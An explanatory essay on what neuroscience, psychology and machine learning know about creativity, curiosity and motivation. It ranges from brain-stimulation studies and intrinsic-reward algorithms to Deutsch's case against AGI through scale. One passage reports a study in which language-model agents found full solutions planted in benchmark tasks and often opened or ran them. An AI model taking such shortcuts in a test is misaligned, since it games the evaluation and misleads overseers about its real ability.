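However, the researchers detected no difference between the patients with a planned site in the default network and the other four. The effect looked specific to the network only after they regrouped the patients by how closely the point actually stimulated was connected to it. They had a good reason to check, since brains shift during surgery, but regrouping 13 people after the first analysis failed provides weak evidence. The stimulated objects also always came second, so tiredness or harder objects could explain part of the drop.

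Shofty also worked on the follow-up, *Default mode network electrophysiological dynamics and causal role in creative thinking* (Bartoli, Devara and colleagues, 2024). The 13 patients this time had epilepsy and already had electrodes inside their brains. The recordings showed the default network responding early, while patients looked at an object and silently thought of uses for it. Nine of the patients received stimulation during the middle third of the experiment.

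The result was the reverse of the earlier one. Originality fell, while the variety of ideas and the number of categories they came from did not change significantly. Originality was measured as the distance in meaning between the object and the suggested use, on a scale from 0 to 2, and the median dropped from 0.97 to 0.94. It recovered when the stimulation stopped, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation. But the drop was tiny, and all nine stimulation sites were in the default network, so there was no comparison with stimulation elsewhere in the brain.

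The side of the brain stimulated may explain why the two experiments had different results. Shofty and colleagues stimulated only the left side and suspected that the right matters more for originality. Six of the nine patients in the later experiment received stimulation on the right. This explanation is a guess, because the scoring also changed. The experiments support the claim that disrupting the default network can interfere with the uses task, but their results differ on which part of the task is affected.

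### Is there one thing to find?

Researchers turned to brain networks partly because they had little success linking creativity to individual regions. In 2010 Arne Dietrich and Riam Kanso reviewed 72 experiments on divergent thinking, artistic creativity and insight. They found contradictory results and no single brain region or mental process on which creative thinking depended.

In *Mapping Neuroimaging Findings of Creativity and Brain Disease*, Kutsche, Taylor and colleagues (2025) looked for a common pattern in 415 brain locations that had been active during creative tasks in 36 studies, with 857 participants. The locations were spread across the brain, but when the researchers used scans of 1,000 other people to see what each location was connected to, 86% of the studies fitted a single circuit. The circuit centres on the right frontal pole, behind the forehead, where activity tends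 to fall as activity in those locations rises. Kutsche and colleagues speculate that this region holds creativity back, perhaps through self-criticism. That would fit reports of people who become more creative when certain kinds of dementia damage their brains.

*Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, a January 2026 critique of this family of methods, argues that such analyses repeatedly sample the same table of brain connections, so they produce much the same network from almost any set of locations, including random ones. Kutsche and colleagues had found that their circuit differed from those derived from random locations and from memory tasks. Their result may therefore hold, but it needs testing with another method.

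Dietrich (2024), in *Where in the brain is creativity?*, argues that the search for creativity in the brain is a mistake because psychologists agree that creativity consists of many different processes but run experiments as though it were one. A typical experiment subtracts brain activity during an uncreative task from activity during a divergent-thinking task and treats the remainder as creativity. But divergent thinking can fail to produce anything creative, and people can be creative by narrowing down options, as Edison was when he worked methodically through the possibilities. Dietrich compares the search to phrenology, the nineteenth-century theory that assigned traits such as secretiveness to parts of the skull.

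He thinks creative painting happens in the parts of the brain used for painting, and creative mathematics in the parts used for mathematics, with nothing extra involved. *Divergent and convergent creativity relate to different aspects of semantic control* (2025) gives him some support, because skill at finding many uses and skill at finding one connecting word were associated with different patterns of brain connection. Kutsche's circuit, if it holds up, would count against him, since it covers music, writing and drawing as well as divergent thinking. Either way, neuroscientists know roughly which parts of the brain are active during a short creative task, but very little about what those parts are computing.

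### Darwin reads Malthus

Charles Darwin's discovery of natural selection shows how much all this leaves unexplained. In 1837 he started a notebook on how species change. One early idea, which he gave up, was that species have a fixed lifespan, as individuals do. In the autumn of 1838 he read Thomas Malthus's essay arguing that human populations tend to outgrow their food supply. He later said he had read it for amusement. Darwin realised that animals and plants must be in the same struggle, that those with helpful variations would tend to survive, and that over time this could produce new species.

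Campbell's theory fits Darwin's story quite well. Darwin filled notebooks with guesses, dropped the bad ones and kept a good one, and making many guesses improved his chances of finding it. But the theory doesn't explain why natural selection was among his guesses.

An associative theory can help explain how Malthus's essay led Darwin to natural selection. Darwin also knew a lot about how breeders choose which animals to mate, and reading about the struggle for food could have reminded him of it. The connection clearly mattered, since Alfred Russel Wallace also had Malthus in mind when he arrived at the same theory twenty years later. But the essay had been in print for forty years by the time Darwin read it, and plenty of its readers must have known how farmers breed sheep. A theory about how easily one idea brings up another doesn't explain how Darwin and Wallace worked out what would follow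 if the struggle for food determined which animals bred.

The brain studies explain even less. Darwin's default and executive networks were presumably both active, but they would also have been active if he had been thinking of uses for a shoe. Nobody has scanned a person making a discovery like his, and even the closest research is only distantly related. *Meta-analysis of fMRI studies related to mathematical creativity* (2025) pooled 44 papers on mathematics with 56 on creativity, found by searching for terms such as "addition" and "metaphor".

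### Partial understanding, or none of the relevant kind

Some researchers conclude that science partly explains creativity. In a review of the network studies, Beaty (2018) links their findings to retrieving memories, suppressing the obvious response and turning attention inward. Psychologists can study each of these processes separately, and if creative thinking consists of them, any advance in understanding memory or attention also helps explain creativity. On this view, Darwin used the same mental processes as volunteers in the scanner, but for much longer and with far more knowledge.

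This verdict depends on the two kinds of thinking being similar enough. The best evidence for that comes from the study by Beaty and colleagues, where creativity scores correlated at 0.54 with people's reports of their own creative activities and achievements in the arts and sciences. That correlation is high enough to make the tests hard to dismiss as trivial, but few of those achievements can have been much like the theory of natural selection.

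The other verdict is that this research doesn't provide the relevant kind of understanding. Deutsch can accept everything in it and still hold this view, because he is asking how a mind creates a new explanation. He can even accept Campbell's outline, since he follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows through guesses and criticism, a process close to variation and selection. Deutsch thinks we still lack an account of how people make guesses that explain something, and the research supports him on that point. The theories with the most evidence behind them are about finding remote associations, and the theory that best fits Darwin doesn't explain where his guesses came from.

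Dietrich is just as unimpressed by what neuroscience has found, but his reason casts doubt on Deutsch's claim that a single idea is missing. If creativity is many ordinary processes in different combinations, there may be no single secret to discover. Deutsch could reply that creating explanations is one ability even if creativity in the everyday sense is not. Experiments in which people think of uses for bricks and shoes can't settle that, because the participants don't have to explain anything.

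## How far curiosity and motivation are understood

In creativity experiments, psychologists tell people what to work on, whereas Darwin chose his own problem and stayed with it for more than twenty years before he published. He presumably did so partly out of curiosity, the desire to know something for its own sake. Motivation is the broader term for whatever gets people to act and keeps them going.

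Curiosity is in one respect easier to study than creativity, because researchers can turn simple theories of curiosity into working programs. They define a score that rewards learning something new and train a system to raise it. They can then check whether the system explores well and whether people explore in the same way.

### Wanting to know

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued in 1960 that novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity make people curious by raising their arousal. In his theory, people try to keep arousal near a comfortable level (summarised in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026). For example, someone who hears a strange noise at night looks for the cause to lower their arousal, while someone bored in a waiting room picks up a magazine to raise it.

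This explains why puzzlement and boredom can both send people looking for information, but not why they want one piece of information rather than another. George Loewenstein's theory from the 1990s explains that preference better. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* explains that he proposed people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Detective writers create such a gap deliberately. Knowing a little about a subject can make people more curious because they notice what they are missing, while knowing a lot eventually satisfies them. Curiosity should therefore be strongest when people are moderately uncertain.

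The weak point is the phrase "what they want to know", because it leaves the wanting unexplained. Few people know how many bricks are in the nearest wall, and pointing this out doesn't make them want to count. Later psychologists added that people are more curious when they expect to learn something by looking further. The learning-progress account turns this into a quantity. According to this account, people are drawn to activities by how fast they are getting better at them.

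### Monsters and their favourite foods

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tested this account in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*. They analysed data from 382 people who played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, a single feature, such as the size of a monster's flame, determined which food it liked. The second family had an extra, irrelevant feature, and in the third the preferred food depended on two features together. The fourth family's preferences were random, so nobody could learn to predict them.

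After some practice, each player had 250 turns to use as they liked. The researchers told about half of the players to learn as much as they could about all four families, and warned them of a test at the end. They gave the others no goal. They paid every player one dollar, regardless of performance.

The researchers then looked for the formula that best predicted each player's choices:

attraction = *a* × recent success rate + *b* × recent change in success rate

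Both quantities came from a player's last 15 guesses about a family. The second, learning progress, compares the earlier guesses with the later ones. The numbers *a* and *b* differed from player to player. A negative *a* means the player liked hard families, and a positive *b* means the player liked families where the success rate was changing. For more than 70% of players, the formula with both terms fit better than the formulas with only one, even after a penalty for its extra complexity.

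Following learning progress also seemed to help people avoid wasting time. Among players who mainly followed it, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose whatever they were getting wrong. But nobody assigned players to these styles at random. A player who can't work out the third family's rule has no progress there to follow, so failure to learn may have caused part of the difference in style.

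The average value of *b* was also close to zero, though individual values varied widely. So the experiment shows that many people's choices respond to learning progress, but not that people in general seek it out. Players told to learn spent 37% of their turns on the random family, more than on any other, while players without a goal spent 23% on it. Trying hard to learn apparently led many people to keep working on something that was only noise.

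Other experiments support the general idea. Poli, Meyer and colleagues found in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* that people stayed longer in an environment while they were learning more from it, and that both novelty and expected progress affected where they went next. The same team found a similar pattern in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), which tested 102 four-year-olds guessing where cartoon characters would hide. But these tasks are all short, and Ten and colleagues note that very little is known about how people organise investigations over longer periods, as scientists have to.

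### The noisy television

The simplest way to make a machine curious is to reward it for being wrong. Since the early 1990s, researchers have built agents that predict what they will observe next and earn a reward when the prediction fails:

reward = −log *p*(what happened | what came before)

A curious agent tries to increase its prediction error, the same quantity that pretraining penalizes. A language model in pretraining learns from whatever text its developers supply, whereas a curious agent seeks out what it can't yet predict. The agent's reward for this is intrinsic, meaning it comes from the agent's own learning and is separate from any score for its task.

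A reward for error has a well-known flaw, which researchers call the noisy-television problem. Suppose an agent can watch random static on a screen or work on a puzzle that it is able to learn. On each visit, the program measures the size of the agent's prediction error:

| | Error on four visits | Reward for error | Reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random static** | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 32 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
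| **Learnable puzzle** | 8, 6, 4, 3 | 8 + 6 + 4 + 3 = 21 | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 |

An agent rewarded for error will watch the static forever, because its errors never shrink. If the reward is instead the drop in error from one visit to the next, the static gives no reward, while the puzzle gives successive rewards of 2, 2 and 1. Once the agent has mastered the puzzle, its reward there also falls to zero and the agent moves on.

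Researchers still disagree about how to measure progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue in *Why learning progress needs absolute values* that getting worse should count as well as getting better. This makes sense because a sudden rise in errors may mean that the rules have changed and there is something new to learn. But errors on real static would also vary. If they were 8, 9, 7 and 8, the changes would add up to zero with their signs and to 4 without them, so ignoring the signs would make the static rewarding again unless the agent averaged over many visits.

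Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) give a general version of the problem in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* They prove that, for an ideal learner, expected surprise has exactly two parts:

expected surprise = expected information about how the world works + noise

If a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads, the next toss carries 0.81 bits of expected surprise, of which 0.31 is information about which coin it is and 0.50 is noise. If the toss comes up tails, the coin must be fair, and expected surprise rises to one bit per toss, all of it noise. An agent rewarded for surprise would therefore expect more reward from the coin once there was nothing left to learn about it.

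Ideally, the system would be rewarded only for the first part. This is easy with the coin because there are just two possibilities, but in most realistic environments nobody can list all the ways the world might work, let alone calculate how likely each one is. Rewarding learning progress is more practical, though the system usually has to keep updating its predictive model as it explores.

### Curiosity as compression

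Jürgen Schmidhuber, who developed many of these ideas from the early 1990s onwards, describes learning progress in terms of compression. A system that can predict its observations can also store them in less space. Compression progress is the amount of space that a new discovery saves:

reward = bits needed before the discovery − bits needed after it

An agent might watch a lamp for 1,000 seconds, storing one bit per second to record whether it is on or off, and then notice that the lamp comes on every other second. If that rule takes 50 bits to write down, it saves 950 bits, and the agent earns that saving as its reward. The agent earns nothing further from the lamp, since there is no more space to save. It would earn nothing from a lamp that flashed at random, because no rule would shorten the record.

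This brings curiosity closer to scientific discovery, since Newton's laws replace long tables of planetary positions with a few short equations. But the Babylonians' eclipse cycles also replaced long records with a short rule, without explaining eclipses. In Deutsch's terms, compression progress rewards an agent for finding regularities, whether or not it learns why they hold. A defender could reply that compression progress tends to favor explanations in the long run because they shorten records of many different things at once, as Newton's laws do for planets and tides. That is plausible, but it makes explanation a likely by-product of the drive instead of the agent's goal.

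### Mario, Montezuma and mathematics

The early successes of machine curiosity came in video games. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues trained an agent to play Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game, only a reward for failing to predict the consequences of its own actions. The agent still learned to get through more than 30% of the first level. A likely reason is that dying sent it back to a part of the game it could already predict.

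Random network distillation, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2018, measures novelty in a different way. It uses two neural networks. One has random parameters that never change, so it turns each image from the game into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The other learns to guess that list:

reward = (guess − fixed network's answer)², added up over the list

Suppose the fixed network turns the picture of a new room into (0.2, 0.9) and the learning network predicts (0.5, 0.5). The reward is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. After many visits, the prediction might be (0.2, 0.8) and the reward only 0.01, which encourages the agent to find another room. The method doesn't predict what comes next, so events don't count as novel just because they are unpredictable. But a screen that kept showing unfamiliar pictures could still keep the agent watching.

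The OpenAI team tried this on Montezuma's Revenge, an old platform game in which a player must do many things correctly before scoring any points. Agents that learned from the score alone had made almost no progress, but the new agent beat the average human score. Games like this suited the method because doing well in them mostly means surviving and reaching new rooms. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes a different approach, the 2019 method Go-Explore, which sends the agent back to promising places to explore from there.

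Researchers have since applied similar rewards to language models. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematical problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model settle too early on a few ways of answering such problems, so they gave the model a bonus for answers it had been unlikely to write. They measured how unlikely an answer was by averaging −log *p* over its tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave each token. A cap on the bonus kept the model from favoring unusual answers over correct ones.

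Averaged over four sets of test problems, the score rose from 48.2 to 50.6. On the 2024 edition of one competition exam, this meant less than one more correct answer out of 30. When the researchers kept the bonus at full strength throughout training, the average stayed at 48.2. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the general reason. An agent usually learns from the sum of two rewards:

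total reward = task reward + η × intrinsic reward

If η, the weight on exploration, never shrinks, the agent can keep exploring things it already understands and miss the best way to do its task. Developers therefore use curiosity in these systems as a temporary training aid and switch it off when it is no longer needed.

### Is a surprising answer a curious one?

Amayuelas and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, deny that the bonus in *CDE* measures curiosity. The bonus depends on how unlikely the model's words are under its own predictions, and producing unusual text doesn't require learning anything about the world. They reserve the term for an agent that predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions during the task, chooses actions partly for what it will learn from them, and keeps what it learned when it no longer has the text it was working from. They say open-ended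 curiosity also requires the agent to decide what to investigate.

These requirements come from Schmidhuber's own tradition, so it isn't surprising that rival methods fail them. They are still useful, because each describes something a person investigating a new material would do and an agent trying random experiments would not. Current language-model agents mostly fail the third and fourth. Their predictions can improve as they read the results of their actions, but they generally act to finish the task, and their weights don't change afterwards.

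Some experimental systems come closer. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, *WorldLLM* (2025) meets the first four requirements without changing the language model's weights. It keeps a list of hypotheses in plain English, looks for observations they fail to predict, and revises the hypotheses. In this system, rewarding prediction error worked better than rewarding learning progress, because progress was hard to estimate. The noisy television is only a problem for prediction-error rewards where there is a lot of noise.

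Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether a model's ability to learn from the text it is given could let researchers calculate learning progress with little computation. They proved that no practical reward of this kind gives an unbiased measure of information gained in every environment. The approach does work when the state left by earlier experiments doesn't affect the outcomes of later ones, as with separate measurements of the same unknown quantity. In such tests, their agents learned to collect data well.

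*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary agents notice something useful that they weren't looking for, by placing complete solutions in three sets of computing tasks. In AppWorld, where agents handle things like email and calendars, the help page listed a command described as returning the full solution. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw the command in 97.5% of attempts but used it in 0.5%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks, three models found the solution in about 80% of attempts and opened or ran it in 37–50%.

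Some of the findings fit poorly with the idea that models ignore available solutions because developers may have trained them not to cheat. When gpt-oss-120b had a larger reasoning budget, it used the Terminal-Bench solutions in 37% of attempts instead of 11%. It seems more likely that the model noticed the solutions more often than that it became more willing to cheat. A model trained narrowly on AppWorld tasks succeeded on the first try 44.2% of the time, compared with 34.5% for a model trained on more varied tasks, but it was less likely to use the solution and less likely to succeed at least once in ten tries.

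None of the three models tested was among the strongest available by late 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date. The study still shows that getting better at a task and getting more curious can be different things, and that training on narrow tasks can improve one while damaging the other. ARC-AGI-3, which is built from unfamiliar games, is a newer test of whether agents can explore.

### Better than expected

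Reinforcement learning treats motivation as the pursuit of reward, and there is good evidence that the brain does something similar. In the 1980s Sutton and Andrew Barto described an algorithm called temporal-difference learning. Its central quantity is the reward-prediction error, the difference between how well things are going and how well the learner expected them to go:

error = reward now + expected future reward − what the learner expected before

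A positive error makes the learner value the situation more and repeat the action that led to it, while a negative error does the opposite. According to Transformer, researchers only later realised that the brain's dopamine system runs on the same algorithm.

The classic evidence comes from the 1990s, when Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine cells while monkeys learned that a signal meant fruit juice was coming. If the juice is worth 1 and the monkey doesn't yet expect it, the error when it arrives is 1 − 0 = 1, and the cells fire. After training, the signal raises the monkey's expectation from 0 to 1, so the cells fire at the signal. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 − 1 = 0 and there is no extra firing. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 − 1 = −1, and the cells briefly fire below their normal rate when it was due.

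This is among the best available explanations of motivation, because the same equation describes both the behaviour and the activity of the cells. Dopamine also has roles the equation doesn't describe, for example in movement. Nor does the equation explain why juice is worth 1. Presumably evolution does, since animals that didn't value sugar and water left fewer descendants.

Knowledge may work in a similar way. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* describes evidence that dopamine circuits respond to the prospect of new knowledge much as they respond to food, and that people remember things better when they are curious. This helps explain how curiosity can move someone to act, but not why a person is curious about one subject rather than another, as Darwin was about species.

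### Can one number stand for every goal?

Sutton's much broader reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, went further by proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For instance, a squirrel that wants only to avoid hunger still needs to see nuts, remember where it buried them and outwit other squirrels.

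If this is right, nobody has to program curiosity or creativity separately. An agent in a rich enough environment would develop them because they lead to reward. That would strongly support the view that AGI doesn't have to wait for a theory of either. But the claim is only about what reward could produce in principle. It includes no estimate of how much experience an agent would need, and natural selection took billions of years.

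The reward hypothesis is more precise, and mathematicians can say exactly when it is true. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, where a history is a sequence of things the agent observes and does. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest step can represent the ranking if and only if it meets five conditions:

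| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Completeness** | Any two outcomes have a ranking, even if it is a tie | Refusing to rank justice against mercy |
| **Transitivity** | No going round in circles | Apple over banana, banana over chocolate, chocolate over apple |
| **Independence** | Adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options changes nothing | Preferring an apple to a banana, but a coin flip for banana or chocolate to one for apple or chocolate |
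| **Continuity** | Some gamble between the best and the worst outcome is exactly as good as the middle one | Refusing any risk of death, however small, for a penny |
| **Temporal indifference** | An earlier step can shrink the differences between later outcomes but can't reverse their order | Wanting a different dinner from yesterday's |

The first four are the standard conditions of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan point out that even these exclude goals many people consider reasonable, such as valuing both happiness and justice without a common scale. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) raises a related objection to Silver and colleagues, who hold that one number can represent weighted combinations of several aims. A weighted combination works, but somebody has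 to choose the weights beforehand.

Curiosity can violate the fifth condition. A reader may be equally keen on two unread books, but after finishing the first, she would rather read the second than reread the first. Reading the first book has turned a tie into a preference, which the fifth condition forbids. A reward that depends only on the latest step can't express this preference, because the value of reading a book depends on whether she has read it before.

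This result doesn't refute the hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues note that the first four conditions are enough if the reward can depend on the whole history. A reward for learning progress works this way in practice, since it depends on what the agent's model has already learned. But the result does mean that curiosity is a poor fit for the simplest kind of reward, where each event has a fixed value.

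There is also a trivial way to make the hypothesis true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that someone who already knows which action they want an agent to take in every situation can assign +1 to that action and −1 to any other. Such a reward describes the behaviour perfectly but doesn't help find it. So even where the hypothesis holds, a goal has to come from somewhere before anyone can turn it into a reward.

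### Paying people to solve puzzles

A 1971 experiment by the psychologist Edward Deci suggested that paying people for something they already enjoy can make them less eager to do it, which would not happen if motivation were just a sum of rewards. Deci gave 24 students a construction puzzle in three sessions, and in the second he paid half of them a dollar for each shape they built. During a break in every session, the students could do whatever they liked, including carry on with the puzzle. In the third session, when nobody was paid, the students he had paid earlier spent less of their break on the puzzle than they had in the first session, while the others spent slightly more.

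That experiment was tiny, but many others followed. In a 1999 review, Deci, Richard Ryan and Richard Koestner combined 128 of them and concluded that expected rewards, such as money or prizes, usually reduce later interest in an enjoyable task, while praise tended to increase it. Judy Cameron and David Pierce had judged rewards more favourably in an earlier review, and the two sides argued for years about which experiments should be grouped together. The evidence that rewards reduce interest is strongest for tasks people already find interesting and rewards they know about in advance, so it gives no reason to expect that pay would make a dull job less interesting.

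Deci and Ryan explain these results with self-determination theory, which holds that people need to feel that they are acting by choice, are competent, and have good relationships with others. Payment can make people feel that they are solving a puzzle because someone else wants them to. Praise can make people feel competent without taking away their sense of choice.

The monster game supports a moderate version of this. Instructions to prepare for a test helped players learn more overall. Of the 196 players who received them, 88 mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 players who had no goal. The instructions also led some people to waste time on the random family. Ten and colleagues think the instructions helped because players still chose how to reach the goal. Their experiment didn't offer extra money for learning, so it can't settle the dispute about payment.

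Deci's result is evidence against modelling human motivation as the simple sum of rewards that curious machines use. In that formula, switching off the task reward leaves the intrinsic reward unchanged, whereas in people an outside reward can change the interest it was meant to add to. The result doesn't refute the reward hypothesis, because a defender can say that payment taught the students something, for example that the puzzle was a kind of work, and that a complicated enough reward could include the value of acting freely. Deutsch has other reasons for rejecting reward and punishment as a way of making an AGI.

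### Where new goals come from

Some researchers build autotelic agents, which set their own goals. A typical one picks a goal from a collection, tries to achieve it and checks the result. It can use its learning progress to choose goals, so that it doesn't keep repeating what it can already do or attempting the impossible. In another approach, two agents play against each other. One sets tasks and the other tries to complete them.

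In 2020, Cédric Colas and colleagues gave such an agent a way to invent goals. The agent moved around a simulated room, heard a partner describe what it had done, and recombined the words into goals it had never heard. After learning about growing animals, it could set itself the goal of growing a plant. Some of its goals made no sense, such as growing a piece of furniture, but practising them still helped it explore. In Boden's terms, this is combinational creativity applied to goals, and it is psychological creativity because the goals are new to the agent.

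However, people supplied the words, the room and the rule for recombining them. Amayuelas and colleagues find the same limit in more powerful systems. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by repeatedly varying and testing them, chooses its own steps, but people define the score it works towards. AutoDiscovery comes closer to choosing its own questions. It estimates how likely a hypothesis is before and after testing it on real data, and looks for hypotheses whose test results change that estimate most. But people supply the data. Amayuelas and colleagues know of no system that meets all five of their requirements.

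People's goals may also start from things they didn't choose. Nobody chooses to be born curious, and the questions people ask depend on their language, their teachers and what they read. According to psychologists Suzanne Hidi and Ann Renninger, interest usually begins when something in the environment catches a person's attention, and over time it can grow into a lasting interest in which the person comes up with their own questions. If evolution and culture can supply the starting point for human goals, it seems unfair to disqualify a machine because engineers supplied its starting point.

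That is a good reply to anyone who demands goals from nowhere, but it leaves open how the last stage works. A child who became interested in fossils through a museum may later ask why there are seashells on a mountain. Learning progress can help explain why she stays with the question once she starts making headway, but not how she came to see the shells as a problem when most people who walk past them don't. Loewenstein's theory doesn't explain this either, because it begins after a person has noticed a gap in their knowledge.

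Researchers therefore understand fairly well how a given drive steers learning. They can write it as an equation, predict when it will fail and find traces of it in human choices. It is much less clear whether such a drive is the same as human curiosity. Amayuelas and colleagues define curiosity by what a system computes, so for them a machine that meets their requirements is curious, whatever else it lacks. On that view, the similar results in people and machines are a reason to think the two share a mechanism.

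The main difficulty for this view is that people sometimes persist without measurable progress. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, and after he announced a proof in 1993, he took more than a year to repair a mistake in it. An agent rewarded only for recent improvement would have moved on to something easier. Perhaps Wiles was making progress on smaller problems that a better measure would detect, or expected a huge gain at the end. In either case, the measure would have to include his judgment of which small problems mattered and how close he was to an answer, and nobody has an equation for that judgment.

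## Whether creativity must be understood before it can be built

Someone can agree that nobody has an equation for Andrew Wiles's judgment and still expect a machine to acquire judgment as good as his. David Deutsch doesn't expect that. Since *The Beginning of Infinity*, his 2011 book, he has argued that people will have to understand how minds create explanations before they can build a machine that does it. He made the case again in the magazine Aeon in 2012, in a book chapter in 2019 and in several interviews. Put together, it has five steps:

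1. A brain is a physical object, and a general-purpose computer can imitate any physical object. Some program would therefore think as a person does.
2. The ability that sets people apart is creating explanations.
3. People create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Extrapolating from data can't do this, and neither can the pursuit of a fixed score.
4. Nobody can specify a program with this ability by describing or testing its output.
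5. So somebody must first work out a theory of how minds create explanations.

Deutsch's conclusion follows only if a creative program can't be produced without either a theory of creativity or a test of the program's output. Natural selection produced human creativity without either, so his argument depends heavily on how he accounts for evolution.

### Brains as computers

In Sana's 2025 podcast interview *The beginning of infinity*, which shares its title with Deutsch's book, Deutsch argues briefly that brains are universal computers. Turing described a machine that can run any program by following a few simple rules. A person can follow the same rules by mental arithmetic, so a brain can compute whatever that machine can, given enough time and memory. No known kind of computer can compute anything more, though some are faster. A brain is therefore the same kind of hardware as the computers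 that run chess engines and language models, and the important difference is the program each one runs.

In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch gave a more vivid version of the argument. In this version, one part of the brain is responsible for love, and someone is born without that part. It affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that computed the same signals and adjusted the same chemicals could replace it, and the person could then fall in love.

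The philosopher John Searle objected that the computer is just the latest metaphor for the mind, after steam engines and telegraph systems. In the Oxford Martin School essay, Deutsch answers that it isn't a metaphor, because the known laws of physics imply that a computer can imitate a brain. He would be wrong if brains relied on undiscovered physics that computers can't imitate, which he thinks is unlikely. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a blog post about the Aeon essay, agrees that a thinking machine must be possible but doubts that anyone can reduce recognition to an algorithm. If a computer can imitate a brain, though, some algorithm does recognise things, even if it is too complicated for anyone to write down.

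People who expect scale to produce AGI usually rely on this step as much as Deutsch does, so it isn't where they disagree.

### A cat opens a door

Deutsch sharply distinguishes creating explanations from everything else brains do. Patel raised cats as a possible counterexample. A cat that has never seen another animal open a door may climb onto a countertop and jump on the handle, which looks like a guess followed by an experiment. Deutsch thinks it is instinct. A wolf chasing a rabbit never meets the same pattern of trees twice, but its genes supply a program good enough to steer it through, and another wolf would do the same in the same circumstances. A dog stuck in a bush just shakes itself because it has no concept of making things worse briefly to get out. People can tell a story round a campfire about a wolf that nearly ate them, which Deutsch considers the same kind of activity as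 forming an explanation.

This makes it hard to distinguish creativity from a sophisticated program by behavior alone. If a sophisticated inherited program can explain any clever thing a cat does, a sophisticated trained program can do the same for a computer. Storytelling no longer helps, since language models tell stories too.

Gustav Söderström, the co-president of Spotify and one of the interviewers in the Sana podcast, pointed out that engineers roughly copied the design of neural networks from biological neurons, and that the networks now produce text many people can't tell from a person's. He suggested that the simplest explanation is that they do what people do. Deutsch replied that much of what people do isn't creative. Adding 357 to 753 in your head is mindless, because the aim is fixed and you only have to apply what you know. A gardener, by contrast, is still working out what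 the garden should be while she digs it.

That is a fair reply to anyone who argues from fluent text alone. But it leaves Deutsch without an agreed way to tell creative work from a good imitation. He expects a future theory to supply one, and until it does, nobody can use his distinction to show that a particular machine is not creative.

### Why the year 2000 surprised nobody

Deutsch, like Karl Popper, rejects induction, the idea that minds get their theories by assuming that the future will resemble the past. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion of the Aeon essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes his example. On thousands of days, every calendar he saw showed a year beginning with 19, yet he wasn't surprised when the year began with 20.

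Several people in the discussion replied that good statistical methods aren't so naive. Bayesian updating shows what they mean. One theory is that years begin with 19 and the other two digits could be anything, which gives each new year a 1 in 100 chance of being the one that came. Another is that each year is one more than the last, which predicts every new year with certainty. Bayes' rule then gives:

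odds in favour of counting = starting odds × 100^(number of new years seen)

After ten new years, the odds have shifted towards the counting theory by a factor of 10^20, and that theory predicts that 2000 comes after 1999. So a Bayesian predicts the year correctly, but only if someone has already thought of the counting theory. Deutsch made this complaint in 2019.

Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, includes every possible guess, so nobody has to think of the right one. Each guess is a computer program that reproduces the data so far, with a starting weight of 2^(−length in bits), so shorter programs count for more. But no computer could ever try all the programs, because there are about 10^301 that are exactly 1,000 bits long, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

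One contributor to the LessWrong discussion said that creativity is just search. Another answered that this was "correct, but not helpful", much like saying that dark matter is just physics. Deutsch also accepts, in his 2019 chapter *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, that a person's quest for understanding is a search through a space of ideas far too large to search exhaustively. Both sides can therefore agree that the space contains good guesses and that a mind has to reach them early, but they disagree about whether anyone needs a theory of how to do that.

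Patel also asked how a theory with no serious rivals can become better supported, which Bayesians describe as a rise in its probability. Deutsch said that a successful experiment gives people more arguments against alternatives, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The Bayesian description is probably more useful to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. But neither description explains where the theory came from, so accepting either one would not bring an AI developer closer to building a machine that has ideas.

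### Choosing not to win

Deutsch's case against fixed scores starts from chess. Any position leads to a tree of possible continuations too big to search completely, and the engine looks for a branch that ends in checkmate. Deutsch says that every improvement since Turing designed the first chess program in 1948 has come from confining the search more tightly to promising branches. That isn't quite true, because faster hardware also let Deep Blue examine more positions. But his description fits AlphaZero well. In 2017, DeepMind's self-taught program beat a leading engine while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second.

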